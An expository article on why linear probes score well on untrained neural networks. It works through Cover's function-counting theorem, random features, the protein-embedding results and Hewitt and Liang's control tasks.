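# Random-feature theory and the success of linear probes on untrained networks

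## Linear probes and untrained networks

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict a property of the network's input, while the network itself stays frozen. This property, called the probe's target, might be which digit an image shows, whether a film review is favourable, or where on the map a named city lies. The probe is a linear classifier when the target is a category and a linear regressor when it is a number. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers in those years tested whether a classifier could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer of a language model, and they usually took a good score as a sign that the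 model had learned the property.

Some probing studies also ran the same analysis on untrained networks with random weights, and the probes often did well there too. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists several such studies and concludes that scores on trained networks should be compared with scores on random ones. Why probes do well on random weights is partly a mathematical question, and the answer affects how much we can infer from a good score on a trained network.

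### Layers, activations and width

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the layer's width is the number of activations. For one input, the activations of a layer of width *d* form a vector, which is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A thousand inputs give a thousand points, which are the data a probe uses.

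Most language models are transformers. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) gives the standard description. An embedding layer assigns a vector to each token (a word or piece of a word), and a series of blocks then transforms these vectors. Each block contains a self-attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which acts on each position separately. An unembedding matrix converts the final vectors into predictions of the next token. The weights in all these parts start out random, and most are usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training then adjusts them gradually.

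### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher picks a network, a layer and a target, runs a set of labelled examples through the frozen network, and records the activations *h* at that layer. For a text, this often means averaging over all its tokens so that each text yields a single vector. The probe then computes

softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the only things to be learned and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the classes. Fitting means choosing *W* and *b* to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible. Alain and Bengio (2016), who set out the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point to a convenience of this set-up: the fitting problem is convex, so there are no inferior local solutions in which the procedure could get stuck. They compared their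 probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without disturbing the thing they measure.

With two classes, the probe predicts one class on each side of a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. Two sets of points are linearly separable if one hyperplane can divide them perfectly. With a numerical target, such as latitude, the probe is a linear regression, usually scored by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for.

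The important score is held-out accuracy, the probe's accuracy on examples not used to fit it. A probe on a wide layer has many weights, and if it has more weights than examples, it can often fit any labels, even random ones. A counting theorem by Thomas Cover gives the exact conditions. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would be meaningless. When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation instead of a single split. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into ten parts, fit the probe on nine, score it on the remaining one, and repeat until they have used each part for scoring.

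Even a held-out score means little without a baseline. Belinkov asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 would be high or low. If 85% of the examples have the same label, a probe that always guesses that label scores 85. He also notes that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. Whether a target counts as decodable therefore depends on the class of probe and the baseline, and baselines in practice can be lenient. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for instance, fits one linear probe per layer to distinguish the two sides of matched pairs of texts, and defines the "onset" of a property as the first layer where test accuracy reaches 0.6, when guessing would score 0.5.

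### Alain and Bengio's digits

Alain and Bengio gave an early demonstration that random layers help a probe. They took a small image classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two ordinary layers, the last of which did the classifying. They put a probe before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step (pooling shrinks the image by summarising neighbouring values). They trained each probe to name the digit, using a validation set of 10,000 images to decide when to stop. They did this once before training the network and once after it was fully trained.

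Test error fell at nearly every layer of the trained network. It also fell in the untrained network, from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

Alain and Bengio remarked only that random projections can be useful for classifying data, which others had already studied. The position of the drop allows a more specific explanation. A convolution maps *h* to *Ah* + *c* for some matrix *A* and vector *c*. A linear probe applied afterwards computes *W*(*Ah* + *c*) + *b* = (*WA*)*h* + (*Wc* + *b*), which is another linear probe on *h*. So a random linear layer does not let a linear probe compute any new function of *h*, though it may change how easily the probe can be fitted. The ReLU is nonlinear, so a probe applied after it can compute functions of *h* that a linear probe on *h* cannot.

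A probe near the input already classified about 92% of the digits correctly, because MNIST digits are close to linearly separable in their raw form. The random nonlinear layers account for the further drop in error from 8% to 2%. MNIST is an easy dataset, though, and the paper's results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, were much worse. On that dataset, probes on the much larger Inception v3 network had errors of about 100% at the start of training. This is probably in part because the probes, too, had had little time to fit. Each probe also read only 1,000 randomly chosen activations, so the result is weak evidence that the random layers were useless. Still, it is a reason not to treat the drop from 8% to 2% as typical.

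### Untrained and block-randomised networks

People use "random network" to mean several different things. In a strictly untrained network, all weights are drawn at random and never updated. A block-randomised network is a transformer that keeps the trained model's token embeddings but has random weights inside its blocks.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models with three randomised versions. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before the first training step. The first version uses those initial weights. The second replaces every weight matrix of the trained model, including the embeddings, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third does the same but keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices,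 which makes it block-randomised. The paper tests sparse autoencoders (small networks that break activations into separate, hopefully interpretable, features), not probes. On its measures, the two versions matched to the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the initial weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect the cause is the overall size of the weights, which training changes.

Embeddings matter most for probing. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fitted linear probes to a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the trained embeddings alone, and about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through blocks with random weights. The block-randomised network therefore contains a fair amount of geographic information,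 but all of it comes from training, and the random blocks only make it somewhat harder to read. It would be wrong to describe this network as random and conclude that random networks encode geography.

An untrained network's embeddings contain nothing learned, but they still identify tokens, because each token gets its own arbitrary vector and keeps it every time it appears. A probe can learn that one vector stands for "the" and label it a determiner wherever it appears, including in held-out sentences. Heap and colleagues included a control that removes this information by giving every occurrence of a token a new random vector. On their main measure, the control scored near chance, while the randomised networks stayed close to the trained one.

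### Four questions behind one score

A probe score is a single number, and researchers have drawn at least four different conclusions from it. They are answers to four questions:

- Is the information present in the activations?
- Can a linear readout reach it?
- Did training put it there?
- Does the network use it?

A layer can easily contain information about the target. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, no layer can hold more information about the target than the input does. The raw pixels of a digit therefore contain at least as much information about which digit it is as any later layer, trained or not. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a listing of the raw computer file. The listing holds more information, but only the photograph would help someone recognize the lion in time to escape. A wide random layer also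 tends to keep different inputs distinct, so trained and untrained networks usually differ little in whether they contain the information.

Whether a linear probe can recover information depends on how that information is encoded. For example, if the target is whether two binary inputs differ, no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews a similar case in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified the piece on a square as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent", accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Converting between the two labellings requires combining the label with whose turn it is, using the same "do they differ?"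 function, which a linear probe cannot compute.

The third question, about training, requires a comparison with an untrained network, because the trained network's score alone cannot settle it. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a molecule-designing network for eleven chemical properties. An untrained network with the same architecture gave essentially the same scores on every property, and for drug-likeness the gap was within 0.005. They concluded that the probes were picking up how the network encodes atoms and bonds, not anything it had learned. By contrast, *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that, averaged over 247 tasks on word forms and grammar, probes did significantly worse on a randomly initialised model than on the trained one.

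Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and they hold that showing use requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes in the corresponding way. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds an intermediate category between the two. It calls a feature weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on data like those used for fitting, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, still works after researchers alter the inputs on which the feature depends. Even strong decodability doesn't show that the model acts on the signal. An untrained network has no task, so whatever a probe finds in it serves no purpose there.

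### The candidate explanation

Inherited structure in the input explains some of the success of probes on untrained networks. The leading candidate for explaining the rest, such as the fall from 8% to 2% on MNIST, comes from the theory of random features, which are the outputs of a nonlinear layer whose weights are random and fixed. Each unit in such a layer computes a random nonlinear function of the input, and a linear probe can form any weighted sum of these functions. As the layer widens, these sums can approximate more functions of the input, including some that a linear probe could not compute from the input directly. One such function is the "do they differ?" target, which a linear probe can almost certainly compute from a few dozen random ReLU units applied to the two inputs.

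In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that with enough random features, almost any sufficiently smooth target becomes linearly readable, whether or not the network has learned anything about it. In a simulation, they passed two hidden numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through an untrained ReLU network, and fitted a linear readout to recover the two numbers. The readout's R² rose smoothly with the width of the network and was close to 1 at a width of about 100, matching the readout from a trained network of the same size. This was an easy test, with a target of only two numbers and no noise. They treat it as an empirical question whether the theory's limit already applies to real networks at the widths people probe, which run from the hundreds into the thousands.

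## Cover's theorem and the number of labellings a hyperplane can produce

The exact conditions under which a probe can fit any labelling follow from a theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. If each of *N* points gets one of two labels, there are 2ᴺ possible labellings, which Cover called dichotomies. A hyperplane produces a labelling when it perfectly separates the points with one label from those with the other, and the theorem gives the number of labellings that hyperplanes can produce.

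### The formula

Cover, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked with hyperplanes that pass through the origin. Such a hyperplane has a weight vector *w*. It gives one label to every point *x* with *w*·*x* > 0 and the other label to every point with *w*·*x* < 0. Suppose that *N* points in *d*-dimensional space are in general position, which means that every subset of *d* or fewer points is linearly independent. The number of labellings that hyperplanes through the origin can produce is then

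*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 [ binom(*N*−1, 0) + binom(*N*−1, 1) + … + binom(*N*−1, *d*−1) ],

where binom(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*, and is zero when *k* is larger than *n*. The formula depends only on *N* and *d*. Two different sets of *N* points in general position allow the same number of labellings, though usually not the same ones. When *N* is no larger than *d*, the bracket adds up to 2ᴺ⁻¹, so *C*(*N*, *d*) = 2ᴺ and hyperplanes can produce every labelling.

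Most probes also have an offset *b*, so their hyperplanes need not pass through the origin. The usual way to handle this is to append a 1 to every point, which makes the offset the weight on that extra coordinate (Reed and Marks's textbook *Neural Smithing*, 1999). A probe with an offset on a layer of width *m* therefore has *d* = *m* + 1. For points in a plane, *d* is 3, and general position then means that no three points lie on a line.

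The formula is older than Cover's paper. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force that contains most of the same results, credited several earlier writers and traced their method to the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions into which *N* hyperplanes through the origin divide *d*-dimensional space. The two counts are equal because, with the points fixed, each point *x* defines a hyperplane *w*·*x* = 0 in the space of weight vectors, and the label of *x* flips when *w* crosses it. Each region therefore corresponds to a different labelling. Cover added a new proof and applied the count to curved surfaces and to the labels of new points.

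### Adding one point at a time

Cover's proof starts with *N* points, for which hyperplanes can produce *C*(*N*, *d*) labellings, and adds a new point *y*. Each of these labellings extends to *y* in at least one way, because a hyperplane that produces it also puts *y* on one side or the other. The proof then counts the labellings that extend in both ways.

An old labelling extends to *y* in both ways exactly when some hyperplane that produces it passes through *y*. If there is such a hyperplane, a small enough tilt puts *y* on either side without moving any other point across. Conversely, suppose the weight vectors *w*₁ and *w*₂ both produce the old labelling, but *w*₁·*y* is positive and *w*₂·*y* is negative. Every weighted average of *w*₁ and *w*₂ also produces the old labelling, and one of these averages gives zero on *y*, so its hyperplane passes through *y*.

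It remains to count the old labellings that a hyperplane through *y* can produce. The weight vector of such a hyperplane must be perpendicular to *y*, which leaves it *d* − 1 dimensions in which to vary. Only the projections of the old points into those dimensions affect the result, and the projections are still in general position. So there are *C*(*N*, *d*−1) of these labellings, and each of them counts twice in the larger set:

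*C*(*N*+1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d*−1).

This is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle, with different starting values. A single point can go on either side of a hyperplane, so *C*(1, *d*) = 2 when *d* is at least 1, and *C*(1, *d*) = 0 otherwise. Orhan's short notes, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (2014), substitute the rule into itself until only single points remain. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the resulting coefficients as numbers of paths. A path from *N* points back to one has *N* − 1 steps, each of which either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. There are binom(*N*−1, *k*) paths that lower it exactly *k* times, and each contributes 2 if any dimensions are left at the end, which requires *k* ≤ *d* − 1. Summing these contributions gives the formula.

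### Four points in a plane

For points in a plane, *d* = 3. Lines can produce all 8 labellings of three points that are not on one line. For four points with no three on a line, the recursion gives *C*(4, 3) = *C*(3, 3) + *C*(3, 2) = 8 + 6 = 14, so lines can produce 14 of the 16 labellings.

Let the points be the corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The two missing labellings give (0,0) and (1,1) one label and (0,1) and (1,0) the other. This is the "do they differ?" target from the previous section, usually called XOR, and it counts twice because the two labels can be swapped. No line can separate the two pairs, because the square's diagonals cross in the middle, and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line.

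Adding (1,1) after the other three corners, as in the proof, shows why a line cannot produce two of the 16 labellings. For six of the eight labellings of the first three corners, some separating line passes through (1,1), so the new corner can get either label. The other two labellings separate (0,0) from (0,1) and (1,0). Any line that does this also separates (0,0) from (1,1), so a line cannot produce XOR or its complement.

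If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the count is still 14. The two missing labellings give the inner point one label and the other three points the opposite label.

### The capacity 2*d*

If we pick one of the 2ᴺ labellings at random, the probability that a hyperplane can produce it is *C*(*N*, *d*)/2ᴺ. This equals the probability of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin, as Choe (2012) points out in *Haykin Chapter 5*, a set of lecture slides on a textbook by Simon Haykin.

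Consider a layer with 768 activations, a common width in small language models, and a probe without an offset, so that *d* = 768. (An offset would raise *d* by one and change very little.)

With 1,000 examples, the fraction of labellings that are not separable equals the probability of getting at least 768 heads in 999 fair coin tosses. The expected number of heads is about 500 and the standard deviation is about 16, so fewer than one labelling in 10⁶⁰ is not separable.

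With 1,536 examples (2*d*), there are 1,535 tosses, and at most 767 heads means fewer heads than tails. A tie is impossible with an odd number of tosses, so the probability is exactly one half.

With 2,000 examples, the fraction of labellings that hyperplanes can produce equals the probability of at most 767 heads in 1,999 fair coin tosses. About 1,000 heads would be normal, and the fraction is only about one in 10²⁵.

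Orhan's normal approximation to the binomial sum simplifies to a separable share of about Φ((2*d* − *N*)/√*N*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For *d* = 768, the share drops from about 99% at 1,450 examples to about 1% at 1,630. The drop spans a few multiples of √*N* examples, so relative to *N* it becomes steeper as the layer gets wider.

Cover also described this threshold by adding random points with random labels one at a time until no hyperplane fits them all. The largest number of points that a hyperplane can still fit has a mean of 2*d* and a median of about 2*d*, and follows the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get *d* tails. Cover called 2*d* the natural separating capacity, or two patterns per adjustable weight, and noted that it agreed with earlier experiments by Koford and Brown. *Machine learning with neural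 networks* (2019) also derives this mean.

Twice the dimension *d* is an expected value, but Choe's slides wrongly describe it as the maximum number of patterns that a hyperplane can separate. Hyperplanes can always separate up to *d* points in general position, and there is no upper limit for favourable labellings. For example, Reed and Marks mention two well-separated clusters, which a hyperplane can divide however many points they contain.

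The capacity applies to labels assigned by coin toss, and few real targets are like that. In 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a teacher of pattern recognition describes a rule of thumb, based on Cover's result, that the number of features should be at most half the number of examples. The teacher later objected that the calculation treats all labellings as equally probable, which they are not in practice.

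### General position and how data break it

General position is a weak requirement for random points. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) lists several distributions for which it holds with probability 1, so a coincidence such as three points falling exactly on one line has probability zero. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses the same fact for vectors with independent Gaussian entries.

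Real activations are not independent random points, and they can break the theorem's condition. Some vectors may be repeated. On an untrained embedding layer, every occurrence of "the" has the same vector, so a probe cannot give two occurrences different labels, however wide the layer is. The activations may also span fewer dimensions than the layer has. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* notes that the theorem still applies inside the subspace they span, with the smaller dimension in place of *d*. If 1,000 activation vectors from a layer of width 768 span only 100 dimensions, the capacity is 200 instead of 1,536, and the chance that a random labelling of them is separable is negligible.

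*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that Cover's sum is an upper bound on the number of labellings for every set of points, in general position or not. The exact number is harder to find when the points are not in general position, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026). So if a probe perfectly fits random labels on more than about 2*d* examples, the number of weights cannot explain the fit. The likely causes are that the weights were miscounted or the labels were not random.

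Cover's formula can overstate the number of labellings a probe can fit in practice. It counts points as *d*-dimensional even if they miss a lower-dimensional subspace by only a millionth of their length. A hyperplane that relies on such small deviations needs very large weights, but researchers often fit probes with a penalty on large weights or stop the fitting early. A probe fitted this way may fail on labellings that are linearly separable.

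### Why the map must be nonlinear

Multiplying the activations by a large random matrix makes the layer wider but does not make more labellings separable, because a linear probe after a linear layer is equivalent to a linear probe on the layer's input, as the previous section showed. Let the *N* points be the rows of a matrix *X* with *d* columns, and let *A* be a matrix with *d* rows and *D* columns, where *D* is larger than *d*. The rank of *XA*, the number of dimensions its rows span, cannot exceed the rank of *X*. The new points have *D* coordinates but still lie in a subspace of at most *d* dimensions, so the number of separable labellings does not increase.

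Mapping the square's four corners linearly into a thousand dimensions leaves them on one plane, so hyperplanes can still produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings. Four points in general position in three or more dimensions would allow all 16. Reed and Marks use four coplanar points in the XOR arrangement as their example of a very small set that is not separable because it is not in general position.

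A nonlinear map can raise the rank. Adding the product *x*₁*x*₂ as a third coordinate to each corner (*x*₁, *x*₂) raises (1,1) to a height of one and leaves the other three at zero, so the four points no longer share a plane. In these coordinates, the linear function *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ equals 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same, so a plane separates the XOR labelling.

Cover's theorem applies to all maps of this kind. For *d* functions of the input, φ₁ to φ_*d*, the surfaces on which some weighted sum of the functions is zero may be curved in the input space, but each one corresponds to a hyperplane in the space of function values. If the vectors of function values are in general position, these surfaces can again produce *C*(*N*, *d*) labellings, where *d* is now the number of functions. With all polynomial terms up to second order on an image of 784 pixels, the size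 of an MNIST digit, *d* is 308,505. For MNIST, the effective number is lower because some pixels at the edges are blank in every image. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) uses this version of the theorem for networks that consist of fixed filters and nonlinear functions.

Nonlinear functions do not always help, though. Suppose we use circles to separate the four corners, by adding the coordinate *x*₁² + *x*₂². With the offset, *d* is now 4, so four points in general position would have all 16 labellings. But the corners are not in general position. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the new coordinate equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ on the corners, which is a linear function of the old coordinates. The rank does not change, so circles can produce only the same 14 labellings as lines. A random nonlinear layer usually avoids such coincidences, which is one reason random weights are useful.

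### The sentence that people quote

Many people know Cover's theorem as an informal sentence about complex classification problems. According to this sentence, a nonlinear map into a space with many dimensions makes it more likely that a hyperplane can separate the classes than a map into a space with few. Choe's slides present this statement as Cover's theorem on the separability of patterns. Some versions add the condition that the high-dimensional space must not be densely populated.

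The sentence is most likely a paraphrase, and its usual source is Haykin's textbook. It does not appear in Cover's 1964 report. The abstract of the 1965 paper makes the narrower claim that a family of surfaces with *d* degrees of freedom has a natural separating capacity of 2*d* patterns.

The sentence is a reasonable summary, but it can be read as claiming more than the theorem proves. The probability in the theorem comes from choosing a labelling at random. Once the points, the map and the target are fixed, the points are either linearly separable or not. The theorem also does not depend on the complexity of the problem. The condition about a densely populated space is a vague version of the comparison between *N* and 2*d*.

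Choe's own illustration goes against the strong reading. The slides make XOR separable with two functions of the input, exp(−‖*x* − (1,1)‖²) and exp(−‖*x*‖²), which are largest at the corners (1,1) and (0,0) respectively. The points have two coordinates both before and after this map, so extra dimensions cannot explain the separability. The other two corners, (0,1) and (1,0), are at distance 1 from both (1,1) and (0,0), so the map sends them to the same point, and a line can separate that point from the images of (1,1) and (0,0). But no line can now give (0,1) and (1,0) different labels, and the number of separable labellings falls from 14 to 8.

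### Labels that the training set leaves open

Cover also asked how far a set of labelled points determines the label of a new one. The label of a new point *y* is determined if every hyperplane that reproduces the labels of the *N* training points puts *y* on the same side. Otherwise, the label is what Cover called "ambiguous".

The proof of the counting theorem also gives the probability that the training labels leave the label of *y* undetermined. The hyperplanes that separate a labelling of the training points disagree about *y* exactly when one of them passes through *y*, and *C*(*N*, *d*−1) of the *C*(*N*, *d*) separable labellings have such a hyperplane. If all the separable labellings are equally likely, the probability is therefore *C*(*N*, *d*−1)/*C*(*N*, *d*). With three corners of the square as training points and the fourth as the new point, it is 6/8.

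For large *d*, this ratio tends to 1 when *N* is below 2*d* and to 1/(*N*/*d* − 1) when *N* is above 2*d*. The sum for *C*(*N*, *d*−1) is the sum for *C*(*N*, *d*) without its last term. When *N* is below 2*d*, the last term is a tiny part of the total, so leaving it out makes almost no difference. When *N* is above 2*d*, the last term is the largest, and near the end of the sum each term is about *d*/(*N* − *d*) times the one after it. Leaving out the last term then multiplies the total by about *d*/(*N* − *d*), which equals 1/(*N*/*d* − 1).

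For *d* = 768, the two formulas give these values:

| Training points *N* | *N*/*d* | Chance that a random labelling is separable | Chance that a new point's label is undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,536 | 2 | 50% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | about 1 in 10²⁵ | 62% |
| 7,680 | 10 | effectively zero | 11% |
| 77,568 | 101 | effectively zero | 1% |

The last column assumes that the training labels are separable. Random labels would almost never be separable in the lower rows, so those rows apply to labels that follow a linear rule. Even then, the labels of new points become determined only slowly as the training set grows. Cover remarked that, for random labellings, it is misleading to expect a large training set to determine the label of a new point, as people generally do. At 2,000 examples, separability is already strong evidence against random labels,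 but the labels of more than half of all new points are still undetermined.

Even when the training set does not determine a new point's label, a probe still predicts one, because the fitting procedure selects one of the hyperplanes that agree with the training set. This prediction could be better than a guess because points of the same category tend to lie close together, and because some fitting procedures place the hyperplane midway between the two groups. Cover left both factors out of his calculation.

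## Why separable training data do not explain held-out accuracy

Cover's theorem is a popular explanation for the success of probes on untrained networks. The argument is usually that a random nonlinear layer maps the inputs into a high-dimensional space, where a hyperplane can probably separate the two classes, so a linear probe on the layer will score well. *Rethinking the shape convention of an MLP* (2025), a paper on network design, gives a typical version of the separability claim, which is that projecting data into enough dimensions makes linear separability more likely.

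The first step is true of most networks that people probe. The second is true, even for random labels, if the points are in general position and there are fewer than about 2*d* of them. The third does not follow, because Cover's theorem is about the examples used to fit the probe, and researchers score probes on held-out examples.

### Labels assigned by coin toss

Suppose a researcher labels every example by tossing a coin. With 1,000 training examples and a layer of 768 activations, a linear probe can almost certainly fit the labels perfectly. But the held-out labels come from separate tosses, so the training set gives no information about them. Any hyperplane will therefore classify about half of the held-out examples correctly. With *k* equally likely classes, the expected accuracy is 1/*k*, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains.

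*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random class and leaving the training settings unchanged. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their test error was 90%, the same as guessing. When only some of the labels were random, training error was still zero, and test error rose smoothly with the share of random labels.

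With the true labels, the same networks had low error on both the training set and the test set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), which discusses these results, adds that test accuracy on real images stays very good even without the usual safeguards against overfitting. These were deep networks with all their weights trained, but the comparison also applies to probes. Training error was low with both true and random labels, so the ability to fit the training set cannot explain why test error was low only with the true labels. The true labels were related to the content of the images, unlike the random ones.

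The third step also implies the wrong effect for additional training data. Random labels are almost never separable once the number of examples is well past 2*d*. If separability explained good scores, probes should therefore get worse with more training data, but on real targets they usually get better. Cover also showed that below 2*d* examples, the training labels leave the labels of most new points undetermined, so a perfect fit is least informative about new examples in the range where the theorem makes it most likely.

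A probe can do well on new examples even if its training data are not separable. If two groups overlap slightly, a probe may misclassify 5% of the training examples and about 5% of new ones. How well a probe generalizes depends on how well the target matches the similarities that the random layer assigns to pairs of inputs (its kernel at initialization). The number of dimensions alone does not determine that match.

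### Random embeddings of proteins

In *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression Can Predict Protein Function*, Lu, Lu and Moses (2021) compared three pretrained networks with untrained copies. Each network turned a protein's amino acid sequence into a vector, from which a linear regression predicted a measurable property such as brightness. The untrained copies could perform about as well as the pretrained networks. Lu, Lu and Moses wrote that it "follows from Cover's Theorem" that random embeddings work at all.

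To test whether the number of dimensions mattered, they built a small untrained network, with an embedding layer and two layers of sigmoid units, and varied its width from 2 to 2,048. They scored the regression on held-out proteins by Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predicted ranking matches the true one (1 means a perfect match and 0 means no correlation). The three datasets contain variants of a fluorescent protein, versions of a plastic-degrading enzyme called PETase, and light-sensitive proteins called rhodopsins. The table gives averages over five random initializations.

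| Width | Fluorescence | PETase activity | Wavelength rhodopsin absorbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| 32 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 2,048 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Wider random embeddings did better, and Lu and colleagues took this as consistent with the theorem. But all the scores in the table are for held-out proteins, and the theorem covers only the training set. Strictly, it does not cover this training set either, because the targets are numbers and the theorem counts labellings with two labels. The corresponding result from linear algebra is that a linear regression can fit any *N* values exactly if the *N* points are linearly independent, which requires *N* to be at most *d*.

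The PETase training set has 160 proteins, so the regression can fit arbitrary values exactly once the width reaches about 160. In the sweep, the held-out correlation was already 0.65 at a width of 4, and it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 between widths 128 and 256. The rhodopsin training set has 677 proteins, and the correlation was 0.48 at widths of both 512 and 1,024. Most of the improvement therefore came before the regression could fit arbitrary values, and crossing that threshold made almost no difference.

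The random embeddings may have had far fewer usable dimensions than their width suggests. Lu and colleagues write that averaging over sequence positions is the typical way to get one vector per protein. If they did so here, and the small network processed each position separately, then every protein's vector was a weighted sum of about 21 fixed vectors, one for each amino acid and one for a gap. The embeddings would then span at most about 21 dimensions at any width. The PETase scores, which were nearly flat from a width of 16, fit this account. The later rise for rhodopsin fits only if the regression penalised large weights, which can make width matter even when the span stays the same.

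The results also differed greatly between datasets. At a width of 2,048, the correlation was 0.79 for PETase and 0.11 for fluorescence. Neither width nor the ability to fit the training set explains that gap, so it must come mostly from the targets and the data. Another baseline, which involves no random network, supports this. One-hot encoding, which records only the amino acid at each position, beat all the pretrained embeddings on two fluorescence tasks. A linear regression could therefore predict a good deal from the sequence alone.

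Lu and colleagues also warned that a random model with enough parameters may contain some that correlate with a property by chance. This is a danger for anyone who searches a large set of activations for correlations and reports the best one from the same data. But chance correlations do not carry over to new proteins, so they cannot account for held-out scores such as 0.79. Lu and colleagues' advice to check an untrained baseline before crediting pretraining for a score is sound and does not depend on Cover's theorem.

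### When the test set repeats the training set

Fitting the training data can carry over to held-out data when the same items occur in both sets, as is normal in text. Most words in a test set also occur in the training set, and the correct label in part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) depends heavily on the word itself. A probe that memorised one label for each common word would get a good held-out score, even though the test examples were technically new.

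*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise a label for each word. A control task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For part of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the 45 tags of the real task, with about the same frequencies. Since the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The best possible accuracy is the share of words in the test set, counting repeats, that also occur in the training set, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

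A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model with word embeddings computed from spelling followed by two bidirectional recurrent layers, reached 97.2% accuracy on part of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A multilayer probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on random labels.

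A probe could not reach 71.2% if labels were drawn separately for each occurrence of a word, because it could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Cover's theorem is relevant to held-out accuracy here because the probe has to fit word types, and the same types recur in the test set. If each word had a single vector, a linear probe could learn arbitrary two-way labels for about 2*d* words, and a few thousand common words make up most of any English text. This is only a rough guide for ELMo, since a word's vector varies with its context and there are 45 labels.

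The multilayer probe also had more capacity than the task needed. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, its control accuracy fell to 80.6%, while its part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting, was the most popular safeguard at the time, but it did not consistently help.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. It randomly assigned each word type to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control.

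### The untrained baseline

For comparison, Hewitt and Liang ran the same probes on an untrained recurrent network placed on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. Like a block-randomised transformer, this network contains learned information about individual words but not about how to combine them. The control accuracies in this table are the part-of-speech accuracies minus the reported selectivities.

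| Representation | Linear probe: part of speech | Linear probe: control | Multilayer probe: part of speech | Multilayer probe: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

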